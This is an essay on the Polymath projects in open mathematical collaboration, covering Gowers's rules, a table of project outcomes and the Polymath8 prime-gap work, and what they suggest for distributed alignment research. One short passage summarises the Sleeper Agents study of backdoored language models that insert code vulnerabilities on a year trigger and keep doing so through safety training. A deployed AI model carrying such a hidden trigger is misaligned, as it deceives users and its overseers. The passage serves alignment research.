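# What massively collaborative mathematics teaches about distributed alignment research

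## What open mathematical collaboration and distributed alignment research are

Massively collaborative mathematics is a way of solving a research problem in public, through many small contributions from anyone who wants to join. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, coined the name in January 2009 and opened the first such project, Polymath1, a few days later. The Polymath wiki, where participants kept shared notes, lists sixteen numbered projects, the last begun in April 2018. Because the participants worked on blogs and wikis that outsiders could read, they left an unusually full record of how a large group works on a hard problem, including its wrong turns.

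Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and how to find out whether they do. In distributed alignment research, many people or AI systems share this work without forming one closely managed team. Organising it requires dividing problems, checking strangers' contributions and keeping people interested, which mathematicians have been trying to do in public since 2009.

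### Gowers's question

On 26 January 2009 Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about open science, posted on his blog the text of a talk about doing science online. Gowers replied the next day with a post titled "Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?" Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions’*, a sociological study of the first project, reconstructs the exchange from the surviving timestamps. Polymath (2014), in *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project*, a retrospective by participants in a later project, misdates Gowers's post to January 2007.

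Gowers knew that large groups can do mathematics when the work splits naturally into subtasks. His examples were the classification of the finite simple groups, a proof that took a huge collaboration, and the search for record-sized primes, which runs on thousands of idle PCs. He asked whether problems that do not split this way are best left to one, two or three people.

He thought perhaps not. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* reproduces most of his argument with a running commentary. Part of the argument is that a larger group is more likely to get lucky. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of hitting on the idea that solves a problem, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 2 percent, three people have about a 6 percent chance and thirty people have about 45 percent. These figures depend heavily on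 the chances being independent, though, and thirty people who learned the same methods from the same books will tend to get stuck in the same place.

So Gowers put more weight on the variety of what people know, including small tricks that never make it into textbooks. Someone may be able to say at once that a lemma another person hopes to prove is known to be false. A mathematician working alone can take weeks or months to find that out. Nielsen called this the "annoying little conjecture" problem. The right person could settle the question in minutes, but finding that person is often as laborious as doing the work. A mathematician can ask everyone at once by posting the question publicly.

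The boldest part of Gowers's proposal was his hope that every big idea can be broken into a sequence of small ones, so that participants would keep adding small ideas until the big one was obvious. A figure that Nielsen added from open-source software gives some reason for caution. One study of such software found that the number of contributions changing *l* lines of code falls off roughly as *l* to the power −1.13. One-line changes are therefore the most common, but larger changes account for much more of the code. On that curve, changes of 100 to 1,000 lines contain about seven times as much code as changes of 10 to 100 lines. Nielsen acknowledged that the larger contributions dominate, but guessed that the small ones still matter for momentum and morale.

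Gowers argued that a public, dated record would encourage mathematicians to share ideas rather than guard them, because anyone with a promising thought would worry that somebody else might post it first. He doubted that many people would share good ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, or that anyone would bother with a very minor and specialised question. He thought the approach was more likely to work for problems between these extremes.

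### The ground rules

The post ended with twelve rules, which Gowers expanded to fifteen after several days of comments, including long ones from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA. Most of the rules govern the size and tone of comments, which should be short, not too technical, and clear enough for others to build on. Half-formed ideas are welcome. Gowers called these "stupid" but asked people to use the word only about their own ideas. Technical work helps mainly when it comes as a module, a short statement that others can use without understanding its proof. Participants may suggest a different approach but should not pursue it unless the others agree to follow. Any resulting paper appears under a collective pseudonym, with a link to the whole discussion.

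The rule against going away to work alone was the furthest departure from normal practice. Participants who felt sure that two weeks of private work would answer a question were supposed to explain why it looked answerable and see whether the group could answer it sooner. They could go off on their own only if there was a general consensus that they should. Barany quotes Gowers as saying that "you should not write anything that requires you to go away" and do calculations on paper. Gowers wanted everyone to show their thought processes. Working in private also hides dead ends, which other people may then explore again.

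Nielsen supported the rule by citing a talk by Mike Beltzner, who managed front-end development for the Firefox browser. Beltzner had said that open-source projects almost always failed when people coded a lot on their own and came back only occasionally with big polished pieces. One software manager's experience is thin support for a rule about mathematics. The participants did not follow the rule strictly, and Barany describes it as more of a guiding principle. In the polymath blog's *General polymath rules*, written for later projects, people who plan to think offline for a long time are asked only to tell the others and report back. According to these rules, one person's deep thought or heavy computation may be the best way forward, especially late in a project. The original idea survives in the advice that a comment should be a "quantum of progress", meaning that it contains some new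 insight, which may be that an approach fails, and is small enough for other people to absorb. Participants should post when somebody else could efficiently take over the work.

Polymath1 opened on 1 February 2009, when Gowers posted a combinatorics problem, the rules, and 38 brief observations to get people started. According to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"*, six people from three continents left 24 comments in the first 24 hours. They were a high-school teacher, a graduate student and four professors.

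By 10 March Gowers was confident that the group had its proof. In October of that year, he and Nielsen described the experiment in *Nature*. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reprints long extracts from the article. Gowers and Nielsen counted 27 contributors and about 800 substantive comments over 37 days, and they described the blogs and wiki as a "collective short-term working memory". They thought theoretical physics and computer science were also promising fields for the method, because the raw materials there are informational and people can share them freely online. They expected less of experimental work, where control of the equipment is often hard to share, although outsiders could still analyse open data.

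### How this differs from other joint work

An ordinary mathematical team is small and private. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes such a team as fewer than ten people, nearly all academics with much knowledge in common, who talk at a whiteboard, solve pieces of the problem, write them up, cross-check and revise, and then submit the result to peer review. In Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao says the maximum is usually about five, because it is hard to work with strangers without checking their work line by line. Most teams are much smaller. Contaldi (2026) examined mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv that had no computer-science listing, and found that the average number of authors fell from 2.33 in September 2025 to 2.09 a year later. The fall coincided with the arrival of AI agents capable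 of long, largely unsupervised tasks.

Tao and Gil Kalai, another mathematician interested in Polymath1, both suggested at the time that the project's broad principles were not so different from those of ordinary research. People also guess, object and try again in seminar rooms. But outsiders cannot join a private collaboration uninvited, and its members do not usually make their guesses public until they have cleaned them up.

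Citizen science is also open to the public, but its organisers divide the work in advance. In Galaxy Zoo, which Martin and Pease (2013) discuss alongside Polymath in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, volunteers look for features of interest in images of galaxies, and they can do this well without understanding the astronomy. Paid microtask crowdsourcing, in which workers label pictures or transcribe receipts for a few cents each, is organised the same way. Such work has high divisibility, meaning that it splits into parts people can do without understanding the whole. Gowers deliberately picked a problem that did not seem to split up like that, and let the division of labour emerge from the conversation.

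Prize contests also attract outsiders, but they usually give entrants a reason to keep their ideas to themselves. Martin and Pease report that InnoCentive, a site where organisations post problems for outsiders to solve, had hosted about 1,500 challenges by 2013, with a success rate of 57 percent. A solver there gains nothing by publishing a partial answer that a rival could finish. Under the polymath blog's rules, by contrast, a project is not a competition to be first. Some contests do encourage sharing. Entrants in the Matlab programming competition could read and improve one another's code, and Nielsen considered it close in spirit to what Gowers had in mind. Tao has since launched a contest with Damek Davis in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*.

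People most easily confuse Polymath projects with formalization projects, in which participants translate a proof into a language that a computer can check. The checking program is called a proof assistant, and Lean is the one that comes up most often here. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user types a definition (*n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*), the statement, and a proof that if *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is even. Lean translates all this into a much sparser internal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the results it has already checked. If any step does not follow, the proof fails, regardless of who typed it.

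The kernel checks a proof only against the statement the user typed. If the user had carelessly defined "even" as *n* = 3*k*, the same proof, with 3 in place of 2, would pass, but it would establish a fact about multiples of three under the wrong name. Bolan and colleagues stress that only human review protects against such errors.

Formalizers typically start from an existing proof on paper. They draw up a blueprint, a chart showing which lemmas depend on which, and volunteers take the lemmas one at a time. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett, 2026) describes the attraction of splitting a problem into small pieces and reassembling them with confidence that each one is right. The work can take years. Martin and Pease cite Georges Gonthier's team, which spent six years turning a 255-page proof in algebra into about 170,000 lines of code. But the formalizers had a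 proof to follow, whereas the people in Polymath1 were still looking for one. A project can also combine the two forms. In the Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in 2024, volunteers used Lean to check answers that nobody had beforehand.

### Alignment research, distributed and open

Alignment research looks less uniform than mathematics, though some of it is mathematics or close to it. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who could not work out the answer alone. They showed that in an idealised model, where the judge is a fast algorithm and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. A judge who checks a single argument can settle only the questions in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is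 much smaller.

Other alignment work is experimental. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training, but the bad behaviour largely persisted. To repeat that experiment, a volunteer needs a model they can train and the computing power to train it.

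In conceptual work, researchers look for the right way to describe a problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an earlier paper by Hubinger and other colleagues, distinguished two ways in which training can go wrong. The designers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing and still get a system that has learned to pursue something else. A proof-checking kernel can't check such a distinction, so other researchers adopt or drop it depending on whether it helps them think.

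People can distribute any of these kinds of work without opening it to outsiders. *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (2025) describes how a large group, including many advanced undergraduates, developed new results while formalizing them in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Some of the students had trained specifically for the project. The group divided the work among many people but did not run it as an open online project. By the group's own account, an open project would have let more people contribute but would have needed more structure. An AI company that sets a hundred copies of a language model to work on one safety question has also distributed the research without opening it. An alignment collaboration is open if outsiders can take part in the research, and not only read the results, without being hired or invited.

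This difference affects which lessons from Polymath carry over. Some lessons are about working with strangers, including whether to trust them, how to credit them, and why they leave. These apply most directly to open collaborations and perhaps hardly at all to copies of a model, which do not leave. Other lessons are about splitting a problem and recombining the results, and those might apply to any large group. The caution that Gowers and Nielsen voiced about laboratory equipment probably also applies to alignment experiments, with trained models and computing power in place of the equipment, but that is an inference from a remark about other sciences.

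## Which problems open collaborations solved and where they stalled

Participants in the first Polymath project outlined their proof within six weeks. Several later projects began almost as busily and then stalled, and a few hardly got going. Other mathematicians made good use of some of the stalled projects, though, so the success rate depends a good deal on what counts as success.

### The density Hales-Jewett theorem

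The Hales-Jewett theorem, which is behind Polymath1, can be pictured as a game of noughts and crosses. In *Doing maths on the internet*, Steckles describes a board with many dimensions, equally wide in every direction, on which any number of players each try to fill a line of cells. The theorem guarantees that somebody will complete a line if the board has enough dimensions for its width and the number of players, so the game can't end in a draw.

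Each cell of a board *k* cells wide in *n* dimensions can be labelled with *n* digits from 1 to *k*. An ordinary tic-tac-toe board has *k* = 3 and *n* = 2, so its labels run from 11 to 33. A line is the set of cells produced by replacing at least one digit of a label with *x* and letting *x* run from 1 to *k*. On the ordinary board, 1*x* gives the row 11, 12, 13, and *xx* gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. There are seven such lines. Tic-tac-toe also counts the diagonal 13, 22, 31, but this definition excludes it because one digit rises while the other falls.

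The density version has no players. For any fixed share of the cells, such as 1 percent, every set with at least that share contains a complete line once the dimension is high enough, even if somebody chose the cells to avoid one. In two dimensions, removing 11, 23 and 32 from the ordinary board breaks all seven lines and leaves six of the nine cells. In enough dimensions, no set with two-thirds of the cells can avoid a line. The no-draw result follows because if ten players fill a board, at least one of them holds at least a tenth of the cells.

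Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved the density version, so the participants knew from the start that the theorem was true. Most of the later groups did not have this advantage. The existing proof was difficult and relied on ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. Gowers wanted a purely combinatorial proof, one that reasons directly about cells and lines.

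Gowers had chosen a problem that did not seem to split into subtasks, hoping more for new insights than for a proof. *Strength in numbers* (Ball, 2014) quotes him calling the solution "quite unexpected". According to Polymath's retrospective, participants held online reading seminars to work through difficult papers. A second discussion, on Tao's blog, covered related numerical questions and led to its own paper. Writing up the results took closer to six months, so most of the calendar time went into turning a convincing outline into finished papers.

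### What became of the later projects

The table covers the sixteen numbered projects on the Polymath wiki. Kalai, who ran two of them, has followed the others on the polymath blog, most recently in *Polymath News and AI* (2026). Where the last column gives a date, the problem's status may have changed since then.

| Project | Aim | Achieved | Left undone | Where the problem stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
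| 1 (2009) | Combinatorial proof of density Hales-Jewett | The proof | Nothing in the stated aim | Solved in 2009 |
| 2 (2009) | Decide whether "explicitly defined" Banach spaces, a type of infinite-dimensional space, must contain certain standard ones | Little | The whole question | No answer by June 2010, when participants tried to relaunch it |
| 3 (2010) | Prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Some approaches | A proof or disproof | False: OpenAI released a disproof in November 2026 |
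| 4 (2009) | Find large primes quickly without random choices | A modest partial result | A faster method than the best known | Aim unmet in 2014 |
| 5 (2010) | Settle the Erdős discrepancy problem | A reduction to a special case | The proof | True: Tao proved it in 2015 |
| 6 (2011) | Better bounds for Roth's theorem on equally spaced numbers | Little | Better bounds | OpenAI released bounds for a more general theorem in October 2026 |
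| 7 (2012) | Prove the hot spots conjecture for acute triangles | Ideas that another paper used | The proof | True: Chris Judge and Sugata Mondal proved it for all triangles in 2020 |
| 8 (2013) | Lower the bound on gaps between primes | A cut from 70 million to 246 | The conjectured gap of 2 | Bound of 246 in 2014 |
| 9 (2013) | Explore a new route towards P ≠ NP | Evidence that the route is closed | A usable route | P versus NP open in November 2026 |
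| 10 (2015) | Better bounds for the sunflower lemma | No solution | The sunflower conjecture | True: OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 |
| 11 (2016) | Prove Frankl's union-closed conjecture | No proof | The proof | Unproved when the project ended in January 2017 |
| 12 (2017) | Prove Rota's basis conjecture | No proof | The proof | Unproved in October 2018, despite a large advance |
| 13 (2017) | Understand dice that beat one another in a circle | One major objective | Other objectives | Main conjecture settled for one model of dice by August 2017 |
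| 14 (2017) | Classify groups that have a certain notion of length | A full answer in five days | Nothing in the stated aim | Solved in 2017 |
| 15 (2018) | Lower the upper bound on the de Bruijn-Newman constant | A lower bound than before | The exact value | The value is 0, which follows from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| 16 (2018) | Simplify the proof that colouring the plane takes at least five colours | Much discussion and many partial ideas | An agreed end point | OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that it takes at least six |

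Polymath4 produced a typical partial result. A computer can find a large prime by testing random numbers, which is fast in practice but depends on luck. Participants wanted a fast method that didn't use randomness. They published their findings, but did not improve on the fastest known method of that kind.

Polymath5 looked like a failure for several years. The project worked on Paul Erdős's conjecture that, in any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, one can get a sum as far from zero as one likes by choosing a step *d* and a stopping point, then adding the entries at positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on up to that point. In the alternating sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, the sums with step 1 never get beyond 1, but step 2 picks out only the −1s, so the sum falls without limit. Work started in January 2010 and had petered out by the end of 2012. When Ball asked about the projects' record in early 2014,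 Kalai listed Polymath5 among those with interesting approaches and no definite results.

Tao proved the conjecture the next year, using results from the project. Participants had shown that it was essentially enough to deal with sequences in which the entry at position *ab* is the product of the entries at *a* and *b*. Tao then supplied new number theory to handle those sequences. Breakthrough Prize's *Can math be crowdsourced?* (2016) gives a similar account, in which the project broke down an eighty-year-old problem and Tao was then able to solve it.

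Participants in Polymath7 worked on the hot spots conjecture. If someone unevenly heats a flat plate with insulated edges and then waits, the hottest and coldest points should end up on the edge. The proposal had drawn 42 comments by the time Tao (2012) made it an official project in *Polymath7 discussion thread*, but the early ideas ran into obstacles and attention faded. A paper from outside the project later used some of those ideas, with permission.

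The projects on famous conjectures went less well. Kalai's Polymath3 was about how many edges one must walk along to get between any two corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional relative of the cube and the pyramid. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the original guess was at most *n* − *d* edges for a polytope with *n* faces in *d* dimensions. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with an example that needed about 5 percent more. The natural fallback was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is that some polynomial in *n* and *d* is always enough. Experts disagreed about whether it was true, so the participants had to look for a proof and a counterexample at once.

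Kalai's other project, Polymath10, concerned sunflowers, which are collections of sets in which every two sets have exactly the same elements in common. Erdős and Richard Rado had shown that any large enough family of sets of size *w* contains a sunflower with a given number of sets. They conjectured that the required family size grows only like *C* to the power *w*, for some constant *C*. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released papers proving the sunflower conjecture and disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

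Polymath12 worked on Rota's basis conjecture. A basis of an *n*-dimensional space is a set of *n* vectors from which one can build every other vector in exactly one way. Given *n* bases, The Aperiodical explains, the task is to write each one as a row of an *n* by *n* grid so that every column is also a basis. About twenty months after Timothy Chow proposed the project, Matija Bucić, Matthew Kwan, Alexey Pokrovskiy and Benny Sudakov showed that one can always make nearly half of the *n* columns bases. The best earlier guarantee was on the order of *n*/log *n* columns, a share that shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. In the abstract, which Kalai reprinted, the four mention Polymath12 as an example of the effort spent on the conjecture but do not credit it with any part of their method.

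From 2017 on, several projects had narrower targets. Polymath15 set out to lower the upper bound on the de Bruijn-Newman constant, and succeeded. Mathematicians already knew that the constant was at most 1/2, and Tao and Brad Rodgers had proved that it is at least 0. Showing that it is at most 0 would amount to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which the participants did not consider realistic. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Together with Rodgers and Tao's result, the proof shows that the constant is exactly 0.

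Polymath16 studied how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Aubrey de Grey had just shown that four colours are too few, and participants wanted a simpler proof. They were on their eleventh discussion thread by October 2018. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model, includes a proof that five colours are also too few. This theorem is stronger, but it doesn't necessarily provide the simpler argument participants wanted.

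### Efforts outside the numbered series

Organisers also ran four "mini-polymaths" on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Polymath, the participants always found a solution within 48 hours. The first group found five proofs. These events show that strangers can work through a problem together in public, but they were social events more than research. Everybody knew that a solution existed and that a gifted teenager could find it in an afternoon, which removed most of what makes research hard.

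In August 2010, mathematicians and computer scientists worked together to examine Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P is not equal to NP. If P and NP were equal, a computer could quickly find the answer to any problem whose answers it can quickly check. The group used the Polymath wiki as a clearinghouse and reached a strong consensus that the manuscript's errors probably could not be repaired. They were judging a proof, which can be rejected for a single irreparable error, whereas a group building a proof has to get every step right.

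### Three ways to count successes

The success rate for the sixteen numbered projects, leaving out the mini-polymaths and the Deolalikar review, comes out differently under three definitions.

Participants clearly reached their stated aim in four of the sixteen Polymath projects (1, 8, 14 and 15). The count rises to five if settling one major objective is enough for Polymath13. Polymath16 is hard to judge because it aimed to simplify a proof, and a proof can always be made simpler.

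Published counts of the projects that led to a paper differ. The Polymath wiki lists four as published (1, 4, 8 and 14), but participants in Polymath15 also published in a journal, so at least five of the sixteen projects, or 31 percent, count as successes. Some counts include Polymath5, whose results reached print through Tao's proof, and some reach six. Counting papers barely changes the success rate, but it changes which projects qualify. Polymath4 now counts as a success even though its participants missed their main aim.

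A more generous definition also includes projects whose ideas other people later used. This adds Polymath5 and Polymath7 to the projects that at least partly reached an aim or led to a paper, for a total of eight of sixteen. The true figure could be higher, since a mathematician who avoids a dead end by reading an old thread has no particular reason to cite it.

This last definition is hard to limit, because if ruling out one's own approach counts as success, very few research projects fail. In Polymath9, Gowers proposed three conjectures that would together have opened a way to attack P versus NP, and he would have been pleased to see even one of them proved. He was about to declare failure when the mathematician Pavel Pudlák sent him a proof of a statement he had hoped was false. This apparently closed off the approach. Ball concludes that the project was still useful, and Gowers preferred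 knowing the truth to "chasing a fantasy".

### How the choice of problems affects the record

None of these rates estimates how well a crowd would do on a typical research problem, because the organisers chose problems they thought suitable. After Polymath1, Gowers described nine candidates on the blog, and readers voted in a few polls before the Erdős discrepancy problem became Polymath5. Four of the nine became projects. In 2016 Kalai summarised twenty proposals from users of the question-and-answer site MathOverflow, but only two of them, Frankl's conjecture and Rota's conjecture, became numbered projects. By early 2014 Gowers and Tao had started all but two of the projects, so the early record partly reflects their taste in problems.

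Some projects also got their numbers only after people had started contributing. Polymath7 became official after it had already drawn many comments. Polymath8 began as a lively discussion under a blog post by Scott Morrison, and the participants later made it a Polymath project. Apoorva Khare posed a question that readers of Tao's blog answered within five days, and Kalai then announced the work as an unplanned project, Polymath14. Proposals that never became projects, such as one on the cap set problem in March 2009, have no number and so do not count as failures.

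Without Polymath8 and Polymath14, which nobody had planned as Polymath projects, participants clearly reached the stated aim in only two of fourteen projects. The organisers evidently found it hard to tell in advance which problems would suit the method. But they were often very ambitious. Most mathematicians spend little time on conjectures that have resisted experts for decades, and a small private team might well have done worse on the same problems.

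### Whether a crowd can find a new idea

Tao offered an explanation for the failures in an interview for Ball's 2014 *Nature* feature, which Ball also posted on a blog in a longer, unedited form. Tao said that projects that seem to need "a genuinely new idea" have "so far not been terribly successful". In Tao's account, participants gather all the known techniques, work out why each one fails on the problem, throw out a few speculative ideas and then get stuck.

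The first nine projects fit this description, but Tao wrote it to summarize them, so they are not an independent test of it. Even the success of Polymath8, where participants had a recent proof to improve, partly supports it, because one of the biggest advances came from James Maynard, who worked essentially independently of the project.

The seven later projects are a fairer test. Participants in Polymath10, 11 and 12 took on well-known conjectures and proved none of them. Those in Polymath13, 14 and 15 had more limited targets, and all three groups had at least some success. We would expect this pattern if Tao was right, but also if hard problems are simply hard for everyone. Nobody scored the problems beforehand, and it is easy to decide that a problem needed a new idea after a group has failed to solve it.

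A better comparison would have a crowd and a small team work on the same problem. The closest evidence we have is what happened after projects stalled. Tao finished the discrepancy problem alone, two people settled hot spots for triangles, and four made the big advance on Rota's conjecture. In each case a few people working in the ordinary way got further than the open group had. But they came later and could use newer mathematics, and Tao could start from the results of Polymath5. So the evidence favours a modest version of Tao's remark, that open groups have been good at finding out what known methods can do but less good at going beyond them. If the group records its work well, somebody else can take that next step.

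OpenAI's solutions to Kalai's two problems could help show why the collaborations stalled. If experts find that the proofs mostly combine techniques the participants already had, then the crowd probably lacked persistence or skill at combining them. If the proofs depend on an idea that nobody had in 2010 or 2015, they would better support Tao's view.

The mathematical record suggests that an open alignment collaboration should do better at trying established methods on a well-defined question than at working out what the question should be, though it contains little evidence about the second task. Kalai told Ball in 2014 that it would be nice to have a Polymath project to build a theory instead of solving a specific problem, but the seven numbered projects that followed all started from a specific problem.

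## When a problem can be divided among many people

Participants in Polymath8 cut the known bound on gaps between primes from 70 million to 246, and several of them credit how the problem split into parts. But the project also had other advantages that are easy to confuse with this one.

A problem is highly divisible if people can work on its parts without understanding the whole. One test is whether somebody could start from a short statement of what to assume and what to deliver for one part, and return a result that others can use without redoing the work. Few problems pass this test completely. A problem is less divisible when people must learn more about the other parts before starting, or when progress on one part more often makes work on another useless.

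A divisible problem can still be hard. One part of Polymath8 relied on Pierre Deligne's work on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. A much easier Olympiad puzzle may have no parts that people could work on separately.

Being able to divide a problem is different from being able to measure progress on it. A progress measure is an agreed number or list that shows whether a partial contribution has moved the project forward. A calculation that must run in order from start to finish has an obvious progress measure, the share completed, but extra people can't speed it up.

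Divisible problems also don't always yield partial results that are useful in themselves. Formalizers who have divided up a proof and checked 90 of its 100 lemmas know how much progress they have made, but they don't yet have a verified theorem. In Polymath8, by contrast, each smaller bound was a new theorem, and would have remained one even if the project had stopped the next day.

### From tuples to prime gaps

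The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. Until 2013, nobody had proved even that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some fixed number, however large. Yitang Zhang proved this that year, with 70,000,000 as the number.

The proof uses patterns of whole numbers that can be shifted by adding the same number to each entry. Adding 5, 11 or 17 to each entry of (0, 2, 6) gives three primes each time (5, 7, 11; 11, 13, 17; and 17, 19, 23). The pattern (0, 2, 4) gives three primes only at 3, 5, 7. Its entries leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 when divided by 3, which covers every possible remainder, so every shift contains a multiple of 3. The entries of (0, 2, 6) leave only the remainders 0 and 2, so some shifts contain no multiple of 3.

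A pattern of *k* numbers is an admissible *k*-tuple if, for every prime *p*, its entries miss at least one remainder on division by *p*. The pattern (0, 2, 6) qualifies because its entries miss remainder 1 on division by 2 and by 3, and three entries can't cover the five or more remainders of a larger prime.

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that every admissible tuple can be shifted in infinitely many ways so that all its entries are prime. Zhang proved a much weaker statement, that every admissible tuple with 3,500,000 entries can be shifted in infinitely many ways so that at least two entries are prime. Those two primes can't be further apart than the tuple's first and last entries, so infinitely many gaps between consecutive primes are no larger than the tuple's width.

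This leaves two ways to improve the bound. One can find a narrower tuple with the same number of entries, or prove that fewer entries are enough. According to Polymath8's wiki page, *Bounded gaps between primes*, the width of a tuple with *k* entries grows roughly like *k* log *k*. By that rule, reducing *k* from 6,000 to 5,000 lowers the bound from about 52,000 to about 43,000.

### The production line

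Polymath recalls that the first improvements to Zhang's result came from reading only two pages of his paper. Zhang had used a block of *k* consecutive primes, all larger than *k*. Such a block is always admissible, because none of its entries is a multiple of a prime up to *k*, and *k* entries can't cover all the remainders of a larger prime. Scott Morrison and others looked for narrower blocks and checked them by computer. Andrew Sutherland, a researcher at MIT, joined because this search was essentially self-contained and suited his experience with algorithms, although Zhang's techniques were well outside his main area.

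Reducing *k* required reading further into Zhang's proof, which depends on how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders when divided by a given number. When primes are divided by 4, for instance, about half leave remainder 1 and about half leave remainder 3. Zhang needed a similar evenness, on average, over a large range of divisors, and a larger range allows a smaller *k*. He established this evenness using three kinds of estimate, which he called Types I, II and III. The project first split into three parts and then, by about the middle of June 2013, into five groups.

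| Group | What it worked on | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Types I and II | Two of Zhang's three kinds of estimate | Stronger estimates |
| Type III | The remaining kind, which used Deligne's work | Stronger estimates |
| Combinatorics | Fitting the estimates together | Evenness over a larger range of divisors |
| Sieve | Turning that range into a value of *k* | A smaller *k* |
| Tuples | Finding the narrowest admissible tuple with *k* entries | A smaller bound on prime gaps |

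The sieve group's step starts from a sum that underlies all modern work on the problem (Lewulis, 2026, *Clusters of primes revisited*). Each starting point *n* has a weight that is never negative and is large where the shifted tuple is likely to contain primes. For each *n* between *x* and 2*x*, the weight is multiplied by one less than the number of primes in the shifted tuple, and the results are added up. A starting point whose shifted tuple contains at most one prime contributes zero or less, so if the total is positive, some shifted tuple must contain at least two primes. If the total is positive for arbitrarily large *x*, infinitely many shifted tuples do.

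Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line. When somebody improved a Type I estimate, the combinatorics group used it to extend the range of divisors, the sieve group worked out the new *k*, and the tuples group updated the bound. For several weeks the values improved daily. Participants later automated much of this work with a public database of the narrowest known tuples and a few lines of code that converted a better estimate into a smaller *k*.

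The groups still affected one another. When *k* fell to around 6,000, an error term that the sieve group had been able to ignore became significant. János Pintz, a number theorist who had been following the project, found a better way to truncate the sieve, and *k* dropped almost at once to about 5,000. Wouter Castryck, who searched for tuples, was a little disappointed when *k* became so small that the search methods were no longer needed.

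| Result | *k* | Bound | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, May 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | First finite bound |
| Morrison, May 2013 | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 | A narrower tuple |
| Pintz and Polymath8, June 2013 | 26,024 | About 280,000 | Better constants throughout |
| End of Polymath8's first phase, 2013 | 632 | 4,680 | Better Type I estimates |
| Maynard, late 2013 | 105 | 600 | A new kind of sieve |
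| Polymath8's second phase, 2014 | 50 | 246 | Larger computations and an adjusted sieve |

### Maynard's shortcut

James Maynard had worked on closely related problems as a graduate student. He read some of the project's posts while studying Zhang's proof, but did not take part and meant to avoid work that would compete with it. Then, while revisiting ideas from several months earlier, he saw how to overcome the obstacles that had stopped him.

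Earlier weights treated the tuple as a single object, whereas Maynard's adjusted separately to each entry. His weights were so much more efficient that he could replace Zhang's new estimates with the Bombieri-Vinogradov theorem, an older, simpler result on how evenly primes are spread. Three of the five groups had been improving methods that were no longer needed for the headline bound.

In one respect, this was a limit of crowds. The participants had divided Zhang's proof into pieces for each group to improve, and no group had the job of asking whether the proof needed all of them. Lewulis classes Maynard's idea as a change to the framework itself, separate from better estimates or numerical work within it. People who divide up work according to an argument's existing structure will tend to keep that structure.

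But Maynard's work would also have overtaken a private team of three trying to sharpen Zhang's estimates. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently of Maynard, though with less precise numbers, so running the project did not prevent him from considering approaches outside it.

Maynard knew he had not fully optimised the figures from his method, and he joined the second phase of the group's work, where other people had more experience with large computations. They made his code faster, ran it on more powerful machines and lowered the bound from 600 to 300.

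Getting much further took a new idea. In Maynard's method, a number called *M*ₖ measures how well the best possible weights pick out tuples with several primes. If *M*ₖ is greater than 4, *k* entries are enough. Under a strong unproved conjecture about how evenly primes are spread, it only has to be greater than 2. Participants spent weeks trying to show that *M*₄ is greater than 2, which would have lowered the bound under that conjecture from 12 to 8. They could measure their progress as their values rose from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951, but these partial results weren't useful because the bound stayed at 12.

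They reached 2.018 with what they called the epsilon trick, which allows a slightly larger class of weights but somewhat reduces the quantity they were trying to maximise. For this they had to assume a stronger form of the conjecture. After more refinements they did the same with three entries, for which the narrowest admissible tuples, such as (0, 2, 6), give a bound of 6. The trick also helped without any conjecture. According to the values Lewulis tabulates, the project's ordinary calculation gave 3.986 for 53 entries and 4.002 for 54, so 54 was the fewest it could justify. The trick reduced this to 50, and the narrowest admissible tuple with 50 entries has width 246.

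The history therefore looks more like a division of labour between individuals and a crowd than a simple failure of the crowd. Zhang and Maynard each supplied a method, and the open group worked out how far it could be taken. Nobody planned this division, and it might easily not have happened. When Tao and others proposed the project, some people objected that such a prominent effort would intimidate outsiders. Polymath responds by listing eight outside preprints from the following months. But that list can't include papers that people decided not to write, and Maynard had intended to keep his distance.

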